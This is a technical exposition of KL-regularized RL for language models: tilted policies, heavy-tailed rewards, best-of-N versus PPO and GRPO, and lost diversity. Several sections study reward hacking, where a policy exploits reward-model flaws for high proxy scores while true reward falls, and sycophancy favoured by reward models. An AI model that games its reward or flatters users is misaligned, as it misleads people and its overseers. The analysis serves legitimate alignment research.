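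Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with the user. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher mean score on about 30–40% of the prompts. In best-of-N sampling, increasing N made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the rest.

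The analysis assumes the exact tilted policy and a reward model fitted to unlimited data. The 128 answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so their scores may not match those of answers it would give without such instructions. The best-of-N test is stronger evidence because it used the model's own answers, and the result was still in the predicted direction.

The same formula gives a remedy. Where M₁ exceeds M₀, subtracting (1/λ) log(M₁/M₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer returns the share of such answers to exactly a. In the example at λ = 2, the penalty is 1.70. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the base model, the result is the closest to q_λ in KL divergence, which makes it an I-projection of q_λ. The remedy requires a detector of agreement that stays accurate when the policy is trained against it, which they acknowledge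 is the hard part.

### How much a small error can cost

For bounded rewards and a fixed β, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound on the true reward lost by training on a proxy r instead of the true reward v. The loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of v times the root-mean-square error of r under the base model. They conclude that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n, assuming that the models' errors are independent and average to zero on every answer. This assumption fails if raters as a group prefer agreement, because every model in the ensemble learns that preference and averaging doesn't remove it.

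The constant depends on β and can be very large. A toy model in *How to post-train on a surrogate* shows why. The base model gives a bad answer with probability ε. The true reward is −1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, but the proxy gives bad answers a positive score. If that score is 1 and ε is 0.001, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.004, but half of the tilted policy's answers are bad at λ = 6.9 and about 96% are bad at λ = 10.

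Collecting more labels on typical answers is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are one good answer and 1,000 bad ones, each bad answer has base probability one in a million, and a label corrects only the answer it is attached to. Labeling every bad answer takes about 7.5 million samples from the base model on average, but only about 7,500 from a distribution that gives all 1,001 answers the same probability. The paper proposes sampling from an *envelope*, which weights each answer according to the highest probability it could have after training on any plausible correction of the proxy. It reports that in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking, while reward hacking persisted with labels on base-model samples.

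### Heavy tails: high reward for almost no KL

All of this assumes that the tilted policy exists. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx). For such a reward, exp(λr) has an infinite expectation for every positive λ, so no policy tilted toward higher reward exists.

The rate function is still defined, but I(c) = 0 for every c above μ. In the maximization of λc − Λ(λ), every positive λ now gives minus infinity and negative values still don't help, so the best choice is λ = 0. The KL-reward curve is therefore flat, and a policy can reach any expected reward with an arbitrarily small but nonzero KL divergence.

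Kwa and colleagues prove by construction that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can raise the mean reward by any amount g with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Their policy raises the probability that the reward exceeds a high threshold t to about g/t, while keeping the relative probabilities of outputs within each side of t unchanged. The mean reward rises by at least about g. The divergence is roughly (g/t) log(1/P), where P is the base model's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

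Suppose P(r > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. The table shows policies of this kind that raise the mean to 2.5. For the last column, we assume that the true reward is sub-Gaussian with s = 1, so the true reward's gain is at most √(2 KL).

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL (nats) | Largest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.253 | 0.71 |
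| 100 | 0.67% | 0.053 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.067% | 0.0083 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.0067% | 0.0011 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the policy gives an ordinary answer 14,998 times out of 14,999, and its other answers have an average proxy reward of 15,000. The same argument works for targets above 2.5, so there are policies whose average proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must then stay close to its base value or fall below it. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument doesn't require v and e to be independent.

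The result carries over from rewards to language models, because a policy can reweight whole texts by their reward alone, and any distribution over texts is also a token-by-token policy. The result also means that J has no maximum at any β. But many other families of policies have a very high J too, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would usually end at a policy with vanishing KL. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow as well.

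### One extreme draw

Conditioning a batch on a high average reward shifts every answer toward the tilted policy when the reward has light tails. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) prove in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* that under heavy tails, a single draw makes up the whole excess over the expected total. Their theorem covers *subexponential* variables, including power laws and lognormals, for which a large total is about as probable as a single draw of that size somewhere in the batch. Apart from the largest, the draws behave in the limit like n − 1 independent draws from the unchanged base distribution. The largest behaves like a base draw conditioned to exceed the excess.

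The theorem applies only when the total is far enough above its mean. For a power law with finite variance, such as the one in the table, any fixed average above μ is far enough once n is large. For 100 draws to average at least 2.5, their total must exceed its mean by 100. The most likely way for this to happen is for one reward to be a little over 100, which has a probability of about 100 × 1/101.5³, or 10⁻⁴. For 1,000 draws, the same estimate gives 10⁻⁶. If the rewards were Gaussian with the same variance, the probability for 100 draws would be about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

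A randomly chosen answer from a kept batch is therefore the extreme one with probability 1/n and an ordinary base-model answer otherwise. As n grows, its distribution approaches the base model's, even though its expected reward stays at or above c. The inequality in the earlier proof of Gibbs conditioning bounds its KL divergence from the base model by −(1/n) log P(event), which is about 0.014 nats for 1,000 draws. Conditioning thus produces the same kind of policy that Kwa and colleagues construct, so the two accounts still match, but that policy is of no use to a developer.

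If the heavy tail comes from the error, the extreme draw has an extreme error and an ordinary true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove a corresponding result for one answer conditioned on r ≥ t. As t rises, the answer's expected true reward returns to its base value. They assume that the true reward v and the error e are independent, that e is subexponential, and that the tail of v is lighter than the tail of e by more than a factor of t.

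### Tails that allow some tilting

Some rewards fall between these cases, and tilting can raise their mean only up to a limit. Suppose the density of the reward falls like exp(−λ* x)/x⁴. Then the expectation of exp(λr) is finite for λ ≤ λ* and infinite for λ > λ*. At λ = λ*, the exponentials cancel, and the reward under the tilted policy has a power-law tail and a finite mean c*. This *critical mean* is the highest mean that any tilted policy can reach.

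The rate function beyond c* follows from an identity used earlier, applied at λ*:

KL(q||p) = λ*E_q[r] − Λ(λ*) + KL(q||q_{λ*}).

Since q_{λ*} is heavy-tailed, the construction above can raise its mean from c* to any higher c while keeping the last term as small as we like. The infimum of the divergence is therefore λ*c − Λ(λ*), which no policy attains. The KL-reward curve bends upward as usual until c*, then continues as a straight line with slope λ*.

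For example, the reward under the base model might have a density proportional to exp(−x)/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. The base mean is then 1.27, and the critical mean is 1.5, at a divergence of 0.146 nats. Beyond the critical mean, each additional unit of expected reward requires exactly 1 more nat. Training has an optimal policy only when β ≥ 1.

In a batch with an average near some c above c*, n − 1 of the answers look like draws from q_{λ*}, with mean c*, and one answer supplies the remaining n(c − c*). This follows from applying a version of the theorem of Armendáriz and Loulakis, for totals within a narrow window, to q_{λ*}. We can start from q_{λ*} because base-model batches and batches from q_{λ*} have the same distribution once we fix the total. An exponential reward has no such critical mean, because its tilted mean goes to infinity as λ approaches its limit.

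### What researchers have measured

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat as well. The smaller model's scores were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

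Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary texts, and its probability under Llama was about exp(−1340). Using it in 1% of answers would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a divergence of 13 nats. They concluded that these reward models are probably light-tailed. Earlier experiments had still found true reward falling under strong optimization, and they suspected this was because error and true reward are not independent. The sycophancy results of 2026 are an example of such dependence.

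*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) repeats that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy-tailed rewards, its experiments raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept the sign. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model.

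In another experiment, a small model learned to attack a reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, regardless of their meaning. The attacked reward model's scores kept rising, while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. The attacked scores also developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution. However, the theorems concern the tails under the base model, and these scores came from a policy trained to attack.

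The paper recommends replacing the KL penalty with a *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large probability ratios much more. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of q/p under q. For the policy with t = 1,000 in the table above, it is 6.1 nats, compared with 0.0083 nats of KL. In both experiments, the second reward model's scores leveled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. Under a Rényi penalty, the optimal policy is no longer an exponential tilt. At order 2, it multiplies the base probability by how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and the interpretation as a base model conditioned on a high average reward doesn't apply.

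### Are real rewards not bounded?

A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum. This means that no reward is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and the tilted policy exists at every λ. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over that range.

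A bounded reward can cause problems without looking heavy-tailed. Suppose the proxy reward of ordinary answers follows a standard Gaussian distribution and equals their true reward. Suppose also that one answer in a billion exploits a flaw in the reward model and receives a proxy reward of 100, although its true reward is 0.

| KL penalty β | Share of exploits | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
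|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 6.7 | 0.3% | 0.47 | 0.150 | 0.056 |
| 5.6 | 6% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 32% | 32.4 | 0.136 | 6.06 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 98.6 | 0.004 | 20.4 |

The true reward never rises by more than 0.17. Without the flaw, the optimal policy at β = 1 would have raised it by 1, at a divergence of 0.5 nats from the base model. Instead, the optimal policy at that β exploits the flaw in almost every answer, at a divergence of 20.7 nats. A sample of 10,000 base-model answers would almost certainly contain no exploit, and its scores would look Gaussian.

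Conditioning on a high average reward carries the same risk. Ten ordinary answers average at least 2 with probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but ten answers include an exploit with probability 10⁻⁸, and one exploit is enough to reach that average. So about 99% of the batches of ten that average at least 2 do so because of a single exploit. In large batches that average 2, nearly 2% of the answers are exploits, and the average true reward is about 0.16.

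Training may never find such an answer, because it uses only the answers sampled from the policy, and an isolated text with probability one in a billion is unlikely to be among them. The danger is greater if neighboring texts also score too high, because each update then makes the next exploit more probable.

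## Estimating the curve for language models and comparing trained policies with it

The KL-reward curve depends only on how the reward is distributed under the base model, so one can estimate the whole curve without training a policy. In May 2026 Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for two language models and compared the estimated curves with best-of-N and trained policies. Best-of-N came close to the curves, while policies trained with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms stayed well below them.

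### Reweighting a sample of answers

Draw n answers to a prompt from the base model and score them, which gives rewards r₁, …, rₙ. For a tilt strength λ, give answer i the weight

wᵢ = exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ).

The estimates of the tilted policy's mean reward, of Λ(λ) and of the KL divergence are then

ĉ = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Λ̂ = log [(1/n) Σ exp(λrᵢ)]

KL̂ = λĉ − Λ̂.

The same answers can be reused for every λ, so we can trace the curve by trying many values. Subtracting the unweighted average of the rewards from ĉ gives the gain. With several prompts, we use the same λ for all of them and average the gain and the divergence across prompts.

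Suppose ten draws from the three-answer base model give seven answers with reward 0, two with reward 1 and one with reward 2. At λ = 1.32, the weights exp(λr) for these rewards are 1, 3.74 and 14, and the ten weights sum to 28.48. The estimated mean reward is (2 × 3.74 + 2 × 14)/28.48 ≈ 1.246. Since Λ̂ = log(28.48/10) ≈ 1.047, the estimated divergence is 1.644 − 1.047 = 0.597 nats. The single answer with reward 2 has almost half of the total weight.

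That sample was lucky, because only one base-model answer in 20 has reward 2. Ten draws contain no such answer 60% of the time.

| Source of the estimate | Mean reward at λ = 1.32 | KL (nats) | True curve at that KL | Where the estimated curve ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 1.000 | 0.471 | 1.000 | Reward 2 at 3.00 nats |
| 7, 2 and 1 answers with rewards 0, 1, 2 | 1.246 | 0.597 | 1.09 | Reward 2 at 2.30 nats |
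| 7, 3 and 0 answers with rewards 0, 1, 2 | 0.616 | 0.213 | 0.77 | Reward 1 at 1.20 nats |

### What a finite sample misses

Since λrᵢ − Λ̂ equals log(nwᵢ), the estimated divergence is Σ wᵢ log(nwᵢ). This is the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights, which is at most log n. With a sample of 10,000 answers, the estimated curve therefore cannot extend beyond 9.21 nats.

The estimate becomes unreliable well before that, because roughly n exp(−KL̂) of the n answers carry most of the weight. With 10,000 answers, that is about 67 answers when KL̂ is 5 nats and about 3 when it is 8 nats.

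The estimated curve also lies, on average, at or below the true one at every budget. The curve of reward against budget lies below all its tangents, and its height at a budget of Δ nats is the lowest value of β[Λ(1/β) + Δ] over β. Because the logarithm is concave, Λ̂ is too low on average, and taking the lowest value over β can only lower the average further. If the reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the estimate from 10,000 answers ends at a gain of about 3.85, the expected highest reward in the sample, while the true curve at 9.21 nats has a gain of 4.29.

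Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw this bias in their data. With 10 or 100 answers per prompt, their estimated curves were too low and stopped too early. They concluded that about 1,000 answers per prompt are enough, because the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 answers nearly overlapped over most of the range.

That is reasonable for the middle of the curve, but two samples can agree because both miss the same rare answers. In the earlier example where one answer in a billion exploits a flaw in the reward model, the true curve reaches a mean reward of 32 at about 6 nats, while a typical sample of 10,000 answers would give an estimate near 3.5 at the same point.

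### The experiment on safety and summarization

Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied two tasks. For summarization, the base model was Pythia-1B, fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, and the reward model was the same size and trained on human comparisons of summaries. For safety, the prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers, the base model was Zephyr-7B, and the reward model was also based on Zephyr-7B. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt and varied β from 0.01 to 10 and, for best-of-N, N from 1 to 10,000.

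The two training algorithms were PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO. PPO, as described in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), samples answers from the current policy and compares their rewards with a baseline, usually a second network's prediction. It raises the probability of tokens in answers that did better than the baseline and lowers the probability of tokens in the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round. This limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the base model. GRPO uses the same clipping, but its baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

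The table gives the largest gain in reward that each method reached within the range of KL divergence covered by the estimated curve.

| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated curve | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| GRPO, all runs | 1.886 to 2.117 | 0.175 to 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| PPO, all runs | 0.918 to 2.084 | 0.011 to 0.214 |

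On safety, the best GRPO and PPO runs each reached about three quarters of the curve's highest gain. On summarization, GRPO reached 73% and PPO 55%. These percentages compare the highest gains, which may occur at different KL divergences, but in the plots both algorithms also lie well below the curve at equal KL. For summarization, the plot uses a PPO run with a gain of only 0.187 because the learning curves of the two best runs were too noisy.

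### How much the agreement with best-of-N proves

Reweighting and best-of-10,000 agree at the far end of the curve partly because, as λ grows, reweighting puts all the weight on the highest-scoring answer in the sample, which best-of-10,000 would also choose. On safety, the estimated curve ends at 9.14 nats, where almost all the weight for a typical prompt is on one answer. The two methods would therefore have similar gains there even if the true curve were much higher.

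The match at smaller N is better evidence because many answers then contribute to the estimate. It also fits the theory, since for a Gaussian reward, best-of-N gains only 5 to 8% less than the true curve for N between 10 and 10,000.

Some variants come even closer to the curve, such as *best-of-Poisson*, which picks the number of answers at random and then keeps the best one. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, Khalaf and colleagues calculated that its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for its mean reward.

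### How far the trained policies are from the optimum

The shortfall of PPO and GRPO is harder to attribute to estimation error, because the estimated curve is more likely to be too low than too high. The shortfall also implies that these policies are far from the tilted policy in distribution, because any policy's value of J is below the maximum by β times its KL divergence from q_λ. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this identity to justify comparing training methods by their KL-penalized reward.

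The published numbers give a lower bound on the divergence between a trained policy and the exact optimum for its own penalty. The best PPO run on safety had β = 0.02 and a gain of 2.084, so its penalized gain was at most 2.084. At the end of the estimated curve, the penalized gain is 2.764 − 0.02 × 9.14 ≈ 2.581, and the optimum must be at least as good. Dividing the difference of 0.497 by 0.02 gives a lower bound of about 25 nats. For the best PPO run on summarization, with β = 0.01, the same calculation gives about 9 nats.

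These distances are large partly because β is small. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy almost always gives one of the very best answers, so a policy that often gives merely good ones is far from it.

It is less clear how much of the gap is due to the algorithms. The PPO runs differed in settings such as the learning rate and the penalty, and their gains varied by a factor of more than two on safety and almost 20 on summarization, so a single poor run is weak evidence about PPO. The 13 GRPO runs on safety all had gains between 1.89 and 2.12, so small changes in these settings probably would not have closed the gap. But the base models had only 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

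Best-of-N also uses information that a trained model lacks. It can score thousands of answers to a prompt before choosing one, while a trained model has to give a high-scoring answer without seeing any scores, so on a new prompt it depends on what it learned from other prompts. The curve doesn't account for this limitation. Part of the gap may therefore come from answering with a single draw, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in reading it as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning.

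### Reweighted answers and a separate gold reward

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias applied the same reweighting to a proxy reward and measured the effect on a separate *gold reward*, which stood in for the true one. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores and the preference labels for training the proxies, which had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The number of labeled comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000.

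For each proxy, they increased the strength of optimization and recorded the highest gold reward reached. They assumed Gaussian gold rewards and bounded the gain in two ways. One bound is the familiar σ√(2 KL). The other comes from the amount of data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M Gaussian rewards is about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. They therefore expected the peak gold reward to grow like √(log M).

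For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.1% of the variance in the peak under exponential tilting and 99.2% under best-of-N, while a straight line in M explained only about 57%. But log M explained almost as much as √(log M), about 99%, and it fit slightly better when the same proxy had noisy labels. The two are hard to distinguish because √(log M) grows by only 40% over the whole range of M.

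These results support the shape of the KL-reward curve only indirectly, because the fits are against the amount of data rather than KL divergence. If the best KL budget grows in proportion to log M, a curve that rises like √KL would produce the observed peaks, but curves of a somewhat different shape might too. The gold rewards also weren't Gaussian. Aouad and colleagues found that the scores were skewed to the left on all four prompts they examined, which makes the square-root law overestimate the gain. They also trained no policies, so the tilting results describe an approximation to the exact optimum for each proxy.

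Earlier researchers fitted reward directly to the square root of KL divergence. The straight lines that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 came from training runs. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published a more systematic study the same year, also using a gold reward model in place of human raters. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, the gold reward first rose like √KL and then fell. These fits describe how particular methods behaved but do not show how close they came to the best possible reward.

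### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, but training still starts from the base model, and the trained policy may end up close to it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this using GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO stayed closer to their base models and lost less of their earlier ability. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

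To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an algorithm that samples from the current policy but learns only from correct answers, and another that learns from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore comes from whether the model generates its own training answers. Training on its own answers can only raise the probability of answers that the model already gives from time to time.

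Reinforcement learning moves the policy less than supervised fine-tuning does, but it may not move it as little as possible. In a small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to label images of digits, counting any label with the right parity (even or odd) as correct. The perfectly accurate policy closest to the base model is then the base model conditioned on the right parity, which they could compute exactly. A network trained on labels from that distribution forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not found the closest policy.

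They also prove that, with pass/fail rewards and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. The theorem treats training as a series of projections, and the result depends on the form of the updates. If each small update multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(ηr) and then normalizes, the policy is exactly q_λ once the step sizes η add up to λ. Training without a penalty then passes through the tilted policies in order of increasing λ, and stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty.

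Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score, or *logit*, per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If s is the success rate, the gradient for the answer y is q(y)[r(y) − s]. The factor q(y) makes the logit of a common correct answer rise faster than that of a rare one. Take two correct answers with base probabilities 0.06 and 0.04, and one wrong answer with probability 0.90. With very small steps, the odds between the correct answers change as follows:

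| Success rate | Odds under the tilted policy | Odds under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.5 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 99% | 1.5 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Approaching 100% | 1.5 to 1 | Infinite |

At a success rate of 90%, the gradient-trained policy is only 0.10 nats farther from the base model than necessary, although the odds have nearly tripled. A policy can therefore lose considerable variety with only a small excess in KL divergence. A neural network shares its parameters between answers, so it doesn't match either column exactly.

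Removing every KL term can also make training unstable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a sequence, and its error rose during training. A KL penalty for moving away from the policy that had just generated the training samples prevented this. The models started from scratch, so the penalty was not tied to a base model.

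### Lost solutions

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, provides a sharper test. For a pass/fail reward, every tilted policy with λ > 0 has a higher success rate than the base model on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so its pass@k is also higher for every k. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites several studies in which training raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes to below the base model's level. A policy whose pass@k is below the base model's on its training problems cannot be such a tilted policy. On new problems the evidence is weaker, because the training objective doesn't cover them and the drop might come from poor generalization.

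Kruszewski and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. Maximizing J amounts to minimizing KL(q||q_λ), which heavily penalizes a policy for giving answers that are improbable under q_λ but only lightly for omitting some of the probable ones. They instead trained models to approximate a target, the base model conditioned on a correct answer, using a family of divergences that includes the opposite direction, KL(target||q). On formal proofs in the language Lean, the versions closer to KL(target||q) solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they compared, while the versions closer to KL(q||target) did better on a single attempt.

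Both divergences are zero only at the target, so the direction of the divergence can't be the whole explanation. The direction matters only if the network cannot represent the target or training fails to reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports toy experiments on both cases. The answers are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model's answer is one of the nine correct sequences 35% of the time.

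In the first experiment, the policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not represent the tilted policy. At λ = 5, 97% of its outputs were one of the three sequences that repeat a single token. At λ = 10, 97% were a single one of these sequences. The paper attributes this collapse to the policy's restricted form, which explains only part of it. The policy could have kept all three sequences by varying the first token and then repeating it. This would have given perfect accuracy with a smaller divergence from the base model, so training also failed to find the best policy available.

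In the second experiment, the policy could represent every distribution over the sequences, but gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at large λ. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate λ largely prevented the collapse. This suggests reducing the penalty gradually, although the toy model doesn't show how much that would help a large network.

The KL-reward curve therefore limits what any trained policy can achieve, but training may not have produced the distribution at that limit. One can check this directly using the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers. For many pairs of correct answers to the same problem, one could compare the ratio of their probabilities before and after training. Under the tilted policy, these ratios would not change, whatever the value of β.
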